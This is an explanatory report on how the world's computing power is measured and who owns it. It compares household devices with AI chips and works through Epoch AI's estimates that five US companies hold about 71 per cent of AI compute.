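# Who Owns the World's Computing Power: Companies, Governments and Finance

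## What the claim says and how computing power is measured

Computing power, or compute, is the number of calculations a stock of hardware can do per second. The world's computing hardware is in phones, laptops, cars, office servers, university supercomputers and warehouse-sized buildings full of artificial intelligence (AI) processors. Companies, governments, universities and individuals all own some of it. Since 2022 a few technology companies have bought enormous numbers of AI processors, partly with borrowed money. Over the same period, it has become common to claim that most of the world's computing power now belongs to corporations and to financial systems run by stock-market actors, a complaint that critics of the industry had made for years.

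The claim is too ambiguous to check as it stands. "Computing power" could include every phone and laptop, which would count households among the owners, or only AI chips, which would leave them out. "Most" might mean a share of machines, of calculations per second, of electric power or of money. One company can own a computer that another company uses. "Financial systems" could mean the computers inside banks and trading firms, the shareholders of technology companies, or the lenders who pay for new buildings. The evidence is much better for some of these meanings than for others.

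### Lanier and the biggest computers

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made an early version of the argument in *The Local-Global Flip, or, "The Lanier Effect"* (2011), an interview for the online magazine Edge. He began with Walmart, which gathered real-time data on what suppliers could make, where, when and at what price. With enough of this data, Walmart went from being one buyer among many to being, in effect, its own market, and leaving it became risky for everyone whose business had adapted to its servers. Banks and trading firms then copied the method. They used large computers to find tiny differences in price and timing around the world, and to bundle mortgages into securities too complex for anyone to understand. Lanier explains the crash that followed by saying that "finance got networked".

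In both cases the customers saved money at first. Lanier objects that savings help only people who still have an income, and that the same systems reduced what ordinary people could earn.

Two years later, in the book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier called such operations Siren Servers. The historian George Dyson, who introduced an excerpt from the book in Dyson and Lanier's *Share the Digital Wealth*, named four of them: Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google. Graeff (2013), in a *Who Owns the Future?* book review, noted that Lanier's category also included financial companies that trade at high speed and use algorithms to find loopholes in markets. In a later essay for the German cultural institute ifa, *In the Clutches of Big Data*, Lanier added state intelligence agencies and even criminal gangs to the list of possible operators. Software still depends on things people do, such as writing,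 translating and designing, and the book's main economic argument is that the economy is no longer honest if only the third parties who run the biggest networked computers get paid for them.

Lanier knew some of this from experience. He had consulted for Walmart, and the radio station KCRW reported in *Jaron Lanier* that he had also helped the mortgage company Fannie Mae, banks and hedge funds use computerised information. But his argument is about how a firm's computers rank against others on the same network, while the claim here is about shares of the world's computing power. A firm with one per cent of that power could still dictate terms to everyone on its network if nobody else there had a comparable machine or data. Lanier could therefore be right about the power of large servers even if households owned most of the world's computers. In addition, the financiers in his account run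 computers themselves, which is different from owning shares in Google.

Present-day versions of the claim include a percentage. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes open data on AI, five companies "control about two-thirds of the world's compute", up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. The data cover only AI chips, so anyone who repeats the sentence without that detail is making a claim about all computers.

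### Owning, using, controlling and financing

Owning computing power means holding the hardware, using it means running work on it, and controlling it means being able to decide what work it runs. In AI, the owner, user and controller are often different parties. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rented most of their computing power in 2026 from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Google owns many chips that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use because Google has rented them to other firms or assigned them to other work.

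Epoch AI uses an informal rule to assign chips to an owner when several parties have a stake in them. When a laboratory rents chips, Epoch AI counts them for the cloud company that rents them out. When outside investors own part of a data centre through a joint venture or a special purpose vehicle (a separate company set up to own and finance one project), it may still count the chips for the technology company. When a company uses chips to secure a loan, they still count as the borrower's. Epoch AI warns readers not to treat the results as a guide to what each company owns financially. An "owner" in these figures is closer to the company in charge of the chips than to the holder of legal title, so the count excludes financiers without any assessment of how much they control.

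It can also be unclear which company is using computing power. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, and before 2026 OpenAI booked only a fifth of the revenue from these products and did not pay for the computing. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, choices about whether to count such computing as the developer's change the developer's estimated total by around 10 to 25 per cent.

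Financial firms and investors also have different relationships to computing power. A bank that runs its own servers both owns and uses computing power, which is the case Lanier described. A Microsoft shareholder owns part of the company, which owns the chips, and any influence the shareholder has over them comes through votes and the board of directors. Lenders and infrastructure investors are in a third position. Broadcom, which designs chips with Google and others, has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. An investor in such a deal may have a strong claim on the hardware if a customer stops paying, without ever choosing what runs on it.

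### Operations, precision and kinds of chip

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers rate chips in operations per second, or FLOP/s when the operations use floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. The rating is a peak, the most the hardware could do at full speed, and a phone in a pocket does a small fraction of its peak.

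The rating also depends on precision, the number of bits (zeros and ones) the chip uses to store each number. Common formats range from 64 bits, which scientists use for simulations, through 32 and 16 down to 8. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact but faster to process. Halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). AI models work well with less exact numbers, and developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. A figure in operations per second is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the precision. Comparing a government supercomputer's 64-bit speed with the 8-bit speed of a company's AI cluster, for example, makes the company look many times larger than a comparison at the same precision would.

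Processors also differ in what they do well. A phone chip combines a general-purpose processor, a graphics unit and other parts, and runs on a few watts from a battery. A server processor, or CPU, handles varied jobs such as web pages, databases and bank transfers. An AI chip does a narrower job, carrying out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Each one draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

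Statistics on "AI compute" count only certain chips, so they don't give a total for the world's computers. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* excludes CPUs and includes GPUs and TPUs that developers have used to train a notable AI model or that large cloud companies rent out for such work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the future of AI, instead sets a minimum performance just below that of Nvidia's best chip of 2021. Both rules are sensible for a study of AI.

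AI chips run in data centres, buildings that supply thousands of machines with electricity, cooling and fast connections. A cloud provider rents out computers in these buildings over the internet. The largest data-centre operators are called hyperscalers, a term that usually refers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Most are also cloud providers, but in early 2026 Meta had no cloud division and bought its chips for its own products and research. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

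### The H100-equivalent

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has become the standard unit for adding up AI chips of different makes. Epoch AI divides the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the quantity of chips:

H100-equivalents (H100e) = number of chips × (the chip's 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"Dense" means that the measure excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros, a shortcut that inflates some advertised speeds. The H100 does about 2 quadrillion dense 8-bit operations per second and Google's TPUv7 about 4.6 quadrillion, a ratio of roughly 2.3, so one million TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e. Older chips count for much less. In Epoch AI's sales estimates, 20,656 of Google's TPU v4i chips, delivered in late 2022, equal 1,440 H100e, or about fourteen chips to one H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*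 uses the same unit and gives a world total of 17.1 million H100e.

The definition has changed within a short time. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), which estimated company holdings for Epoch AI, used 16-bit speeds. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that gains no speed from the lower precision counts for half as much under the newer 8-bit rule.

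A more serious weakness is that a chip's usefulness depends on its memory, data transfer speed and software as well as its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, the stage in which developers build a model from data. It is less accurate for inference, the running of a finished model, where moving data often takes longer than arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to its *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A company whose chips are well suited to inference could therefore have a larger share of inference capacity than its H100e total suggests.

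Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The chips then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and begin operating. Most ownership figures count sold capacity, which exceeds operational capacity whenever sales are growing.

### Measuring concentration

Economists have two simple ways to express how far a few owners dominate. The five-firm concentration ratio, CR5, is the sum of the five largest shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, HHI, is the sum of the squares of all the shares, in percentage points:

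HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + … + sₙ²

Suppose 25 companies own all the AI chips in a country. The five largest hold 30, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and the other twenty hold 1 per cent each. CR5, the combined share of the five largest owners, is 80 per cent. HHI, the sum of the squares of all the owners' shares, is 900 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 + 20 = 1,670. If one company held 76 per cent and the other 24 held 1 per cent each, CR5 would still be 80 per cent, but HHI would rise to 5,800 because squaring gives more weight to larger shares. HHI is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with a great many tiny owners.

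Calculating HHI requires a separate share for every sizeable owner, which the public data on AI chips do not provide. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world's chips under "Other". That group includes CoreWeave, which probably owned more computing power at the end of 2025 than the AI company xAI, which has its own entry. Chinese companies also appear as a single group. Squaring a group's share as if it belonged to one owner overstates concentration. In the invented country, merging the twenty small companies into one "Other" would raise HHI from 1,670 to 2,050, even though ownership had not changed.

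### Four shares for one company

Even with perfect data, a company's share of computing power depends on the unit used to measure it. Nvidia's sales in the third quarter of 2022 illustrate this because they included both the old A100 and the new H100. The table uses Epoch AI's central estimates for a hypothetical case in which one company bought all of that quarter's H100s and a rival bought all the A100s.

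| Measure | Rival, all A100s | First company, all H100s | First company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 215,200 | 6,106 | 2.8% |
| Operations per second (H100e) | 67,855 | 6,106 | 8.3% |
| Chip power (megawatts) | 86.1 | 4.3 | 4.7% |
| Sales value ($ million) | 2,582 | 153 | 5.6% |

The first company's share is three times as large in operations as in chips, since one H100 performs about as many operations as three A100s. Its share of power and of money is smaller than its share of operations because the newer chip does more for each watt and each dollar. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold but over 66 per cent of the computing power.

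Epoch AI calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated draw, but data-centre operators usually announce the power of the whole site, which is roughly twice as high because it includes cooling and other equipment. Dividing one company's site power by a world total of chip power would therefore roughly double its apparent share.

Revenue is the loosest of the four measures because it depends on whose revenue is counted. A chip maker's sales track new purchases and are a poor guide to the stock of chips already in use. Cloud revenue tracks rented computing power, so it can miss a large owner entirely. Meta is one of the world's four largest owners of AI chips, but its share of cloud revenue in early 2026 was zero because it had no cloud division.

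## Who owns all the world's computers, from phones to servers

In its broadest sense, the claim covers every computer, so the question is how the total in people's homes and pockets compares with the total in companies' buildings.

### The inventory of 2007

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made one of the most detailed attempts to count the world's information technology. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012) describes their inventory of 60 kinds of technology between 1986 and 2007, roughly twice as many as earlier studies had covered. They used more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them for computation alone. They measured computation in instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary command to a processor, such as adding two numbers.

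Computers can be sorted into two groups. General-purpose computers do whatever their users decide. They include personal computers, servers, mainframes, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers each do one job inside another machine. They include the signal processors in modems, the microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, and the graphics chips that draw the picture on a monitor.

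In 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 billion billion (6.4 × 10¹⁸) instructions per second. In 2014 Vipul Naik compiled research notes on the distribution of computation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, using two breakdowns of this figure from Hilbert and López. One covers installed capacity, which is what the machines could do if they all ran at full speed all the time. The other covers effective capacity, which allows for how much people use them.

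| Device | Share of installed capacity, 2007 | Share of effective capacity, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers, including laptops | 66% | 52% |
| Games consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and handhelds | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.3% | 0% |
| Supercomputers | 0.03% | 4% |

Servers, mainframes and supercomputers, which normally only organisations buy, had about 3 per cent of installed capacity. The breakdown is by device, not by owner, and employers and schools owned many of the PCs. But even if organisations had owned half of all PCs, their share would have been only about 36 per cent, and households would have owned most of the world's general-purpose computing power.

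Organisations' share of the world's computing is larger when capacity is weighted by use. PCs used only 6 to 9 per cent of their capacity, according to an estimate cited by Naik, because a PC does very little while its owner reads an email or sleeps. Many people share a server, so it has less idle time. Dividing each type of device's effective share by its installed share shows how heavily it was used compared with the average. The ratio is about 0.8 for PCs and 3.7 for servers, so servers were used between four and five times as heavily as PCs, which would put them at roughly 28 to 42 per cent of capacity. Supercomputers, whose effective share was more than a hundred times their installed share, must have run almost continuously. Together, servers and supercomputers had 3 per cent of the world's capacity and did 15 per cent of its work, which is still a small minority.

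Naik warns that nobody independently vetted the notes, and they contain at least one mistake. In one place they describe the 6.4 × 10¹⁸ figure as computation that computers carried out. It must be capacity, because Hilbert and López put the installed capacity of all computers at 1.96 × 10²⁰ instructions per second and the general-purpose share at 3 per cent, or about 6 × 10¹⁸.

### The other 97 per cent

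General-purpose computers had 41 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 1986 but only 3 per cent in 2007, so counting them alone would miss most of it. Application-specific chips had the rest. Microcontrollers provided most of that share until the mid-1990s, when graphics chips overtook them. Hilbert and López counted only three prominent types of application-specific chip, so the true share was higher. They note that a complete list would in theory include every dice cup and roulette wheel, since each is a machine for generating random numbers.

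Most of this capacity belonged to whoever owned the PC, the car or the microwave oven. A company that had bought every server and supercomputer on Earth in 2007 would have owned about one-thousandth of the total. By this count, the claim about corporations was false in 2007, but the hardware that made it false could do almost nothing except its original job. Naik points out that chips designed for one application cannot really be used for another, so their capacity is little help with new tasks.

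Hilbert and López classed graphics chips as application-specific because their job was to control a display, though they noted that the chips' parallel structure also suited some complex algorithms. Nvidia's AI chips descend from those graphics chips, and the owner of a gaming card can now run a language model on it. Because the user decides what the card does, it now meets Hilbert and López's test for a general-purpose computer. An up-to-date count should therefore include graphics processors, at home and in data centres, and can reasonably leave out chips in appliances such as microwaves.

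The biggest companies' share of the world's computing capacity was still tiny in 2014. Naik guessed that Google and Facebook each had 50 to 100 quadrillion floating-point operations per second, perhaps more, and that the world's general-purpose capacity had grown to between 15 and 50 times its 2007 level. By these guesses, each company had around a tenth of one per cent of the total or less. The comparison mixes instructions with floating-point operations, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

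### How many AI chips there are

The companies' share changed when they began to buy AI chips by the million. Chip makers seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from financial figures. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the AI computing revenue that the company reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price, which is about $25,000 to $31,000 for an H100 depending on the year.

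Nvidia's disclosed shipments provide one good check on Epoch AI's method. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15 per cent too low, a reasonable error for this kind of work. The evidence for other makers is thinner. Epoch AI relies on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, to estimate their numbers, and combines analysts' estimates for Huawei's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Amazon figures as the least certain. Most of the dataset's 90 per cent intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it.

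Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, add up to 0.28 million H100e by the end of 2022, 1.57 million by the end of 2023 and almost exactly 5 million by the end of September 2024. These totals are slightly low because the data for some makers begin only in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026, and its later *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put sales to the end of 2025 at about 20 million, three times the total a year before. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped, but this matters little while sales grow so fast, since chips sold before 2024 make up only about 8 per cent of the 20 million.

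The total for late 2026 has to be estimated from growth rates. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e during 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add 33 million, for a total of about 53 million at the end of the year. Multiplying the 20 million by the 2.6-fold annual growth in 8-bit computing power gives 52 million. The agreement is only a weak check, because both growth rates come from the same sales data.

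The scale is plausible, though. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. That is twice the previous quarter's total, and more than Epoch AI counts for all makes and buyers of AI chips in 2022 and 2023 combined.

Epoch AI estimated that only about 12 million or 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, depending on how long installation takes. At the same proportions, 30 to 40 million of 50 million H100e would be running in late 2026.

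### An estimate for late 2026

AI chips and personal devices can be compared in TOPS, or trillions of 8-bit operations per second. An H100 does about 2,000 TOPS, so 40 million H100e come to 80 billion TOPS.

The total computing power of personal devices is roughly the number in use multiplied by a typical speed. The numbers in use are fairly stable, and round assumptions are good enough: 5 billion smartphones, 1.5 billion PCs, 250 million gaming graphics cards and 200 million consoles. Typical speeds are much harder to estimate. Makers rate the AI circuits in the newest phones at 30 TOPS or more, while an old or cheap phone may reach only one or two. Most PCs have no such circuits. A recent mid-range gaming card reaches around 100 TOPS, but many people still play on older ones.

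The table combines these assumptions in three ways. The low case for AI chips assumes 30 million H100e and fast personal devices. The high case assumes 50 million H100e, which counts every AI chip sold, and slow personal devices. Totals are in billions of TOPS, and the assumed speed of one device is in brackets, in TOPS.

| Hardware | Low case for AI chips | Central case | High case for AI chips |
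|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Smartphones | 100 (20) | 50 (10) | 10 (2) |
| PCs | 15 (10) | 6 (4) | 1.5 (1) |
| Gaming graphics cards | 40 (160) | 20 (80) | 5 (20) |
| Consoles | 8 (40) | 4 (20) | 1 (5) |
| Total | 223 | 160 | 117.5 |
| AI chips' share | 27% | 50% | 85% |

The central case comes out at exactly half only because the inputs are round numbers. The range is more useful, and it is wide enough that the claim could be true or false. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the assumed speed of an average phone. With everything else at its central value, raising that speed from 2 to 20 TOPS lowers the AI chips' share from 67 to 38 per cent. Raising the number of AI chips from 30 million to 50 million increases their share only from 43 to 56 per cent, and the figures for PCs and consoles hardly affect it.

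The phone figure is uncertain partly because it isn't clear what it should measure. A maker's rating covers only one part of the chip, and a phone that runs at that rate for long gets hot and slows down. Counting 8-bit operations also favours hardware built for AI, in phones as well as data centres. A 32-bit count would give a larger share to ordinary processors and older graphics cards.

Past growth offers a rough check on the total for personal devices. General-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 per cent a year between 1986 and 2007 in the figures Naik used, or 61 per cent in Hilbert and López's revised ones. If it had kept growing at those rates, it would reach between 38 and 54 billion trillion instructions per second in 2026. The central estimate for phones, PCs and consoles is 60 billion trillion 8-bit operations per second (60 billion TOPS). The two totals are of similar size, but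 the comparison is weak evidence because instructions and 8-bit operations are different things and a 19-year extrapolation is unreliable.

Companies own the great majority of AI chips and also many PCs. If employers own half of all PCs, that adds about 2 percentage points to organisations' share of the world's 8-bit capacity in the central case. Ordinary servers add less than one point, even if there are 100 million of them at 10 TOPS each. Organisations would then own slightly more than half of the total, and the five companies that hold about two-thirds of AI chips would own about a third.

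The share of AI chips is also growing fast. The 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 came to between 24 and 32 billion TOPS, or 23 to 29 per cent of the total, assuming the same 80 billion TOPS of personal devices. On the central assumptions, the share has roughly doubled in a year. Even in the low case, another year of 2.6-fold growth would bring AI chips to 156 billion TOPS, close to the 163 billion of personal devices.

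How heavily machines are used affects the answer much more than it did in 2007. In the central case, AI chips do more than half of the world's computing as long as they are busier than personal devices, which they surely are. In the low case, personal devices would have to be more than a third as busy as AI chips, on average, to do half of it. PCs in 2007 were about a fifth as busy as servers. If that ratio holds between personal devices and AI chips today, AI chips do about 63 per cent of the work in the low case, 82 per cent in the central case and 96 per cent in the high case. These shares may be slightly too high, because phones used more of their capacity than PCs did in 2007. But most of a modern phone's 8-bit capacity is in graphics and AI circuits that its owner uses for a few seconds at a time.

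### DeLong's idle transistors

In a May blog post, *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) came to a different view of where the capacity is. After his desktop computer, an Apple Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip, took five hours to scan a whole French book and translate it into English, he wondered what fraction of the world's computing power was in his dining room. He estimated that the machine had about 100 TOPS and the world perhaps 10 billion.

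DeLong argues that most of that total is in phones and personal computers, where it does almost nothing. He guesses that supercomputers, busy cloud data centres and well-run company systems have 400 million TOPS, or 4 per cent of the total, but do about 80 per cent of the real work. If all the idle machines had useful work to do, the world could do 20 times as much computing as it does now.

DeLong's totals can't be right if Epoch AI's estimates are even roughly right. He puts all the world's computers at 10 billion TOPS, or 5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold that much computing power in AI chips alone by the end of September 2024, and by the end of 2025 AI chips came to 40 billion TOPS. DeLong's figure for all intensively used computers is further off. It equals 200,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electric power that OpenAI's data centres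 alone had about 1.7 million.

His starting points also look too low. DeLong credits Hilbert and López with a world total of 100,000 TOPS for 2006, but their figure for general-purpose machines in 2007 was 6.4 million trillion instructions per second. One year of growth cannot explain a gap that large. The end of the post also contains an arithmetic error. One hundred TOPS is 0.00002 per cent of the 500 million TOPS that DeLong thinks are in intensive use, so matching 1 per cent of the world's work would take 50,000 people with machines like his, not the 500 he states.

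DeLong presents all this as guesswork, and his post is not entirely consistent about its main point. He first writes that the overwhelming part of computing power is not in people's houses, then places most of it in pockets and on desks. Office desks could explain only a little of the difference.

With the larger count of AI chips, DeLong's claim that most computing capacity sits in personal devices holds in the low case, where they have 73 per cent of the total, but fails in the high case. His estimate that data centres do 80 per cent of the work holds up much better, and is close to the 82 per cent in the central case. However, data centres now need about half of the world's capacity to do that work, compared with the 4 per cent he estimated.

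### Why idle devices are hard to pool

If households do own half of the world's computing capacity, they might in principle combine it and rival the largest companies. Volunteers have tried to pool their computers for years. The largest volunteer network in Naik's 2014 notes, Folding@home, ran at 18 quadrillion floating-point operations per second. That was about half the speed of the fastest supercomputer of the time, the Chinese government's Tianhe-2, which ran at 34 quadrillion. Naik guessed that the world's computers could do at least 10 billion trillion operations per second, so Folding@home had gathered less than two millionths of the total.

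DeLong gives three reasons for such small results. Phones and laptops run on batteries. They are mostly idle or doing trivial tasks, but their spare capacity comes and goes as people use them. And security barriers block strangers' programs, which a pooling scheme needs to run. He allows for exceptions such as Folding@home and cryptocurrency mining.

Both exceptions are jobs that split into independent pieces. A volunteer's computer can receive a small task, work on it alone for hours and return a short answer. If it goes offline, the organisers give the task to somebody else. DeLong's book would divide the same way, with a chapter for each machine.

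Training a large AI model is much harder to divide. Thousands of chips work on the same model at once and must repeatedly exchange results, so the slowest chip or connection holds up all the others. AI chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, while a home internet connection may send a few megabytes per second, around a hundred thousand times less. Running a finished model that is too big for one device poses a similar problem, because the devices sharing it must pass intermediate results to each other for every word they produce. Developers can reduce this traffic by communicating less often or compressing the results, but both methods have drawbacks, and neither solves the problem of phones being unplugged.

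Electricity is another limit. Naik judged that running all the world's computers at full capacity would require prohibitive amounts of energy. In a pooled network, owners would pay to charge their devices and wear out their batteries running other people's computations.

A TOPS in a phone is not equivalent to a TOPS in a data centre, even though a table of ownership counts them the same. The owner of 100,000 AI chips in one building can assign them all to one job immediately. A hundred million phone owners with the same total capacity would first have to find a job that splits into small pieces, agree to do it and keep their phones plugged in.

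## Which companies own the AI chips

Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its dataset, published in April 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), takes estimated sales of AI chips by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei and divides them among the buyers.

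The table gives each owner's share of the roughly 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The figures for the five largest owners come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), and those for the smaller owners come from Epoch AI. The last row is the remainder.

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
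| Microsoft | 3.4 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 1.05 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, together | 1.05 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.35 million | 17% |

Network World wrongly described Amazon as relying about equally on AMD's chips and its own. Epoch AI knows of no major purchase of AMD's AI chips by Amazon, which uses Nvidia's. The totals look sound, since the five companies' holdings add up to 14.2 million H100e, or 71 per cent of 20 million.

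The other owners' computing power has also grown, but more slowly than the five companies'. The quarterly sales in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to about 2.5 million H100e by the end of March 2024. With a 63 per cent share, the five companies had about 1.6 million of these and everyone else had 0.9 million. By the end of 2025, the five companies' total was nine times as large and everyone else's was about six times as large.

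### Why the first totals were lower

Epoch AI's earlier figure of about two-thirds was too low because its total counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The double count added about 1 million H100e, making the total some 5 per cent too large. Epoch AI corrected the error on 15 April 2026. The companies' 14.2 million H100e is 68 per cent of the old total of 21 million and 71 per cent of the corrected total of 20 million. The share rose from two-thirds to 71 per cent in a few weeks because of this correction, not because the companies had bought more chips.

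Epoch AI's ownership shares run to the end of 2025. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final. Buyers have probably added more AI computing power during 2026 than in all earlier years together, so the 71 per cent figure covers less than half of the total by late 2026.

### From Nvidia's revenue to each company's share

Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of all AI computing power, so estimating who owns the chips mostly means dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia does not publish a customer list, but it tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest buyers. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50 per cent. Epoch AI takes this phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta, which has no cloud division, brings the share to around 60 per cent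 in some quarters.

Nvidia makes many of these sales indirectly, through firms such as Dell and Foxconn that build the chips into servers for other buyers. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's statements cover both direct and indirect purchases. If they cover only direct purchases, the five companies own more than the dataset shows.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3 per cent, Amazon for 7.5 per cent and Google for 5.6 per cent. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, about twice as many as any other hyperscaler. Epoch AI averaged the two sources and converted the results into shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was about 88 per cent of its total revenue in 2024.

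| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

The 2025 column involves more judgement because analysts published no comparable split for that year. Nvidia put the combined share of its four large cloud customers at about 50 per cent for most of 2025, while the analysts' older shares for three of them, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, came to only 37 per cent. The fourth, Oracle, was too small to fill the gap alone, so Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon and Google as well. The evidence for Oracle's share is weaker than for the others. Its capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment, was about half of Meta's in 2025, and its managers told investors that the "vast majority" went on equipment. Epoch AI therefore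 gave Oracle slightly more than half of Meta's share.

### Meta's purchases, step by step

Meta is a useful test of the method because it announced in advance how many chips it planned to buy in 2024. The steps below use Epoch AI's sales estimates for that year, excluding the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China and that American companies had no reason to buy.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
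| Meta's share of Nvidia's total revenue, from analysts | 9.5% |
| Divided by 88%, the data-centre part of that revenue | 11% |
| H100 and H200 chips that Nvidia sold in 2024 | 2.67 million |
| Blackwell chips it sold in 2024, at 2.5 H100e each | 0.2 million chips, or 0.5 million H100e |
| Nvidia's total | 3.17 million H100e |
| Meta's 11% | 349,000 H100e |
| Multiplied by 1.04, for lower prices | 363,000 H100e |

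The last step is there because big customers pay less per chip, so a given share of revenue buys a larger share of chips. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that hyperscalers paid 5 to 10 per cent less for servers than smaller cloud companies did. If hyperscalers make up a share h of sales and get a discount d, Epoch AI multiplies their chip counts by

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50 per cent and d at 7.5 per cent, the result is 1.04.

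The same steps give Meta about 306,000 chips in 2024, counting only the H100 generation, which Nvidia calls Hopper. Meta said that January that it planned to buy 340,000, but it never confirmed that it did. Omdia estimated 224,000, though that may cover only part of the year. The calculated figure falls between the two, and the gap between them is a fair indication of how uncertain outsiders are about one company's purchases in a single year.

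Meta also bought from AMD. Omdia estimated that about half of AMD's main AI chip of 2024, the MI300X, went to Meta. Epoch AI counts each MI300X as about 1.3 H100e, and its estimates for the chip total 277,000 H100e in the first nine months of the year, so Meta's half would be nearly 140,000 H100e. Epoch AI treats the half as a high estimate, because it would mean that Meta and Microsoft together took 80 per cent of the chips, which would be unusual.

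The same method gives estimates for Meta of about 0.1 million H100e of Hopper chips in 2023 and about 1.3 million H100e from Nvidia in 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as in 2024. The total for 2023 through 2025 is about 1.8 million H100e. The dataset's figure for Meta is 2.25 million, which leaves a believable remainder of roughly half a million for AMD's chips and Nvidia's older models.

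### Checks and ranges

Companies' published accounts provide a check on their estimated shares of Nvidia's sales. Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia, so its chips should make up a plausible and growing part of their capital spending. By the analysts' estimates, that part reached about 30 per cent at both companies in 2024. But if Meta had still accounted for 11 per cent of Nvidia's sales in 2025, the chips' part of its capital spending would have fallen, even though AI was rapidly increasing its total spending. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to 13 per cent.

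A second calculation, based directly on total capital spending, gave Meta 11 per cent and Microsoft 18 per cent. Those shares would lower the 2025 estimates by about 0.2 million H100e for Meta and 0.3 million for Microsoft. The total for the five companies would hardly change, because Nvidia's own statements limit how much the group can have bought, and most of the chips would be attributed to Amazon, Google or Oracle instead. The 71 per cent is therefore more reliable than any one company's share.

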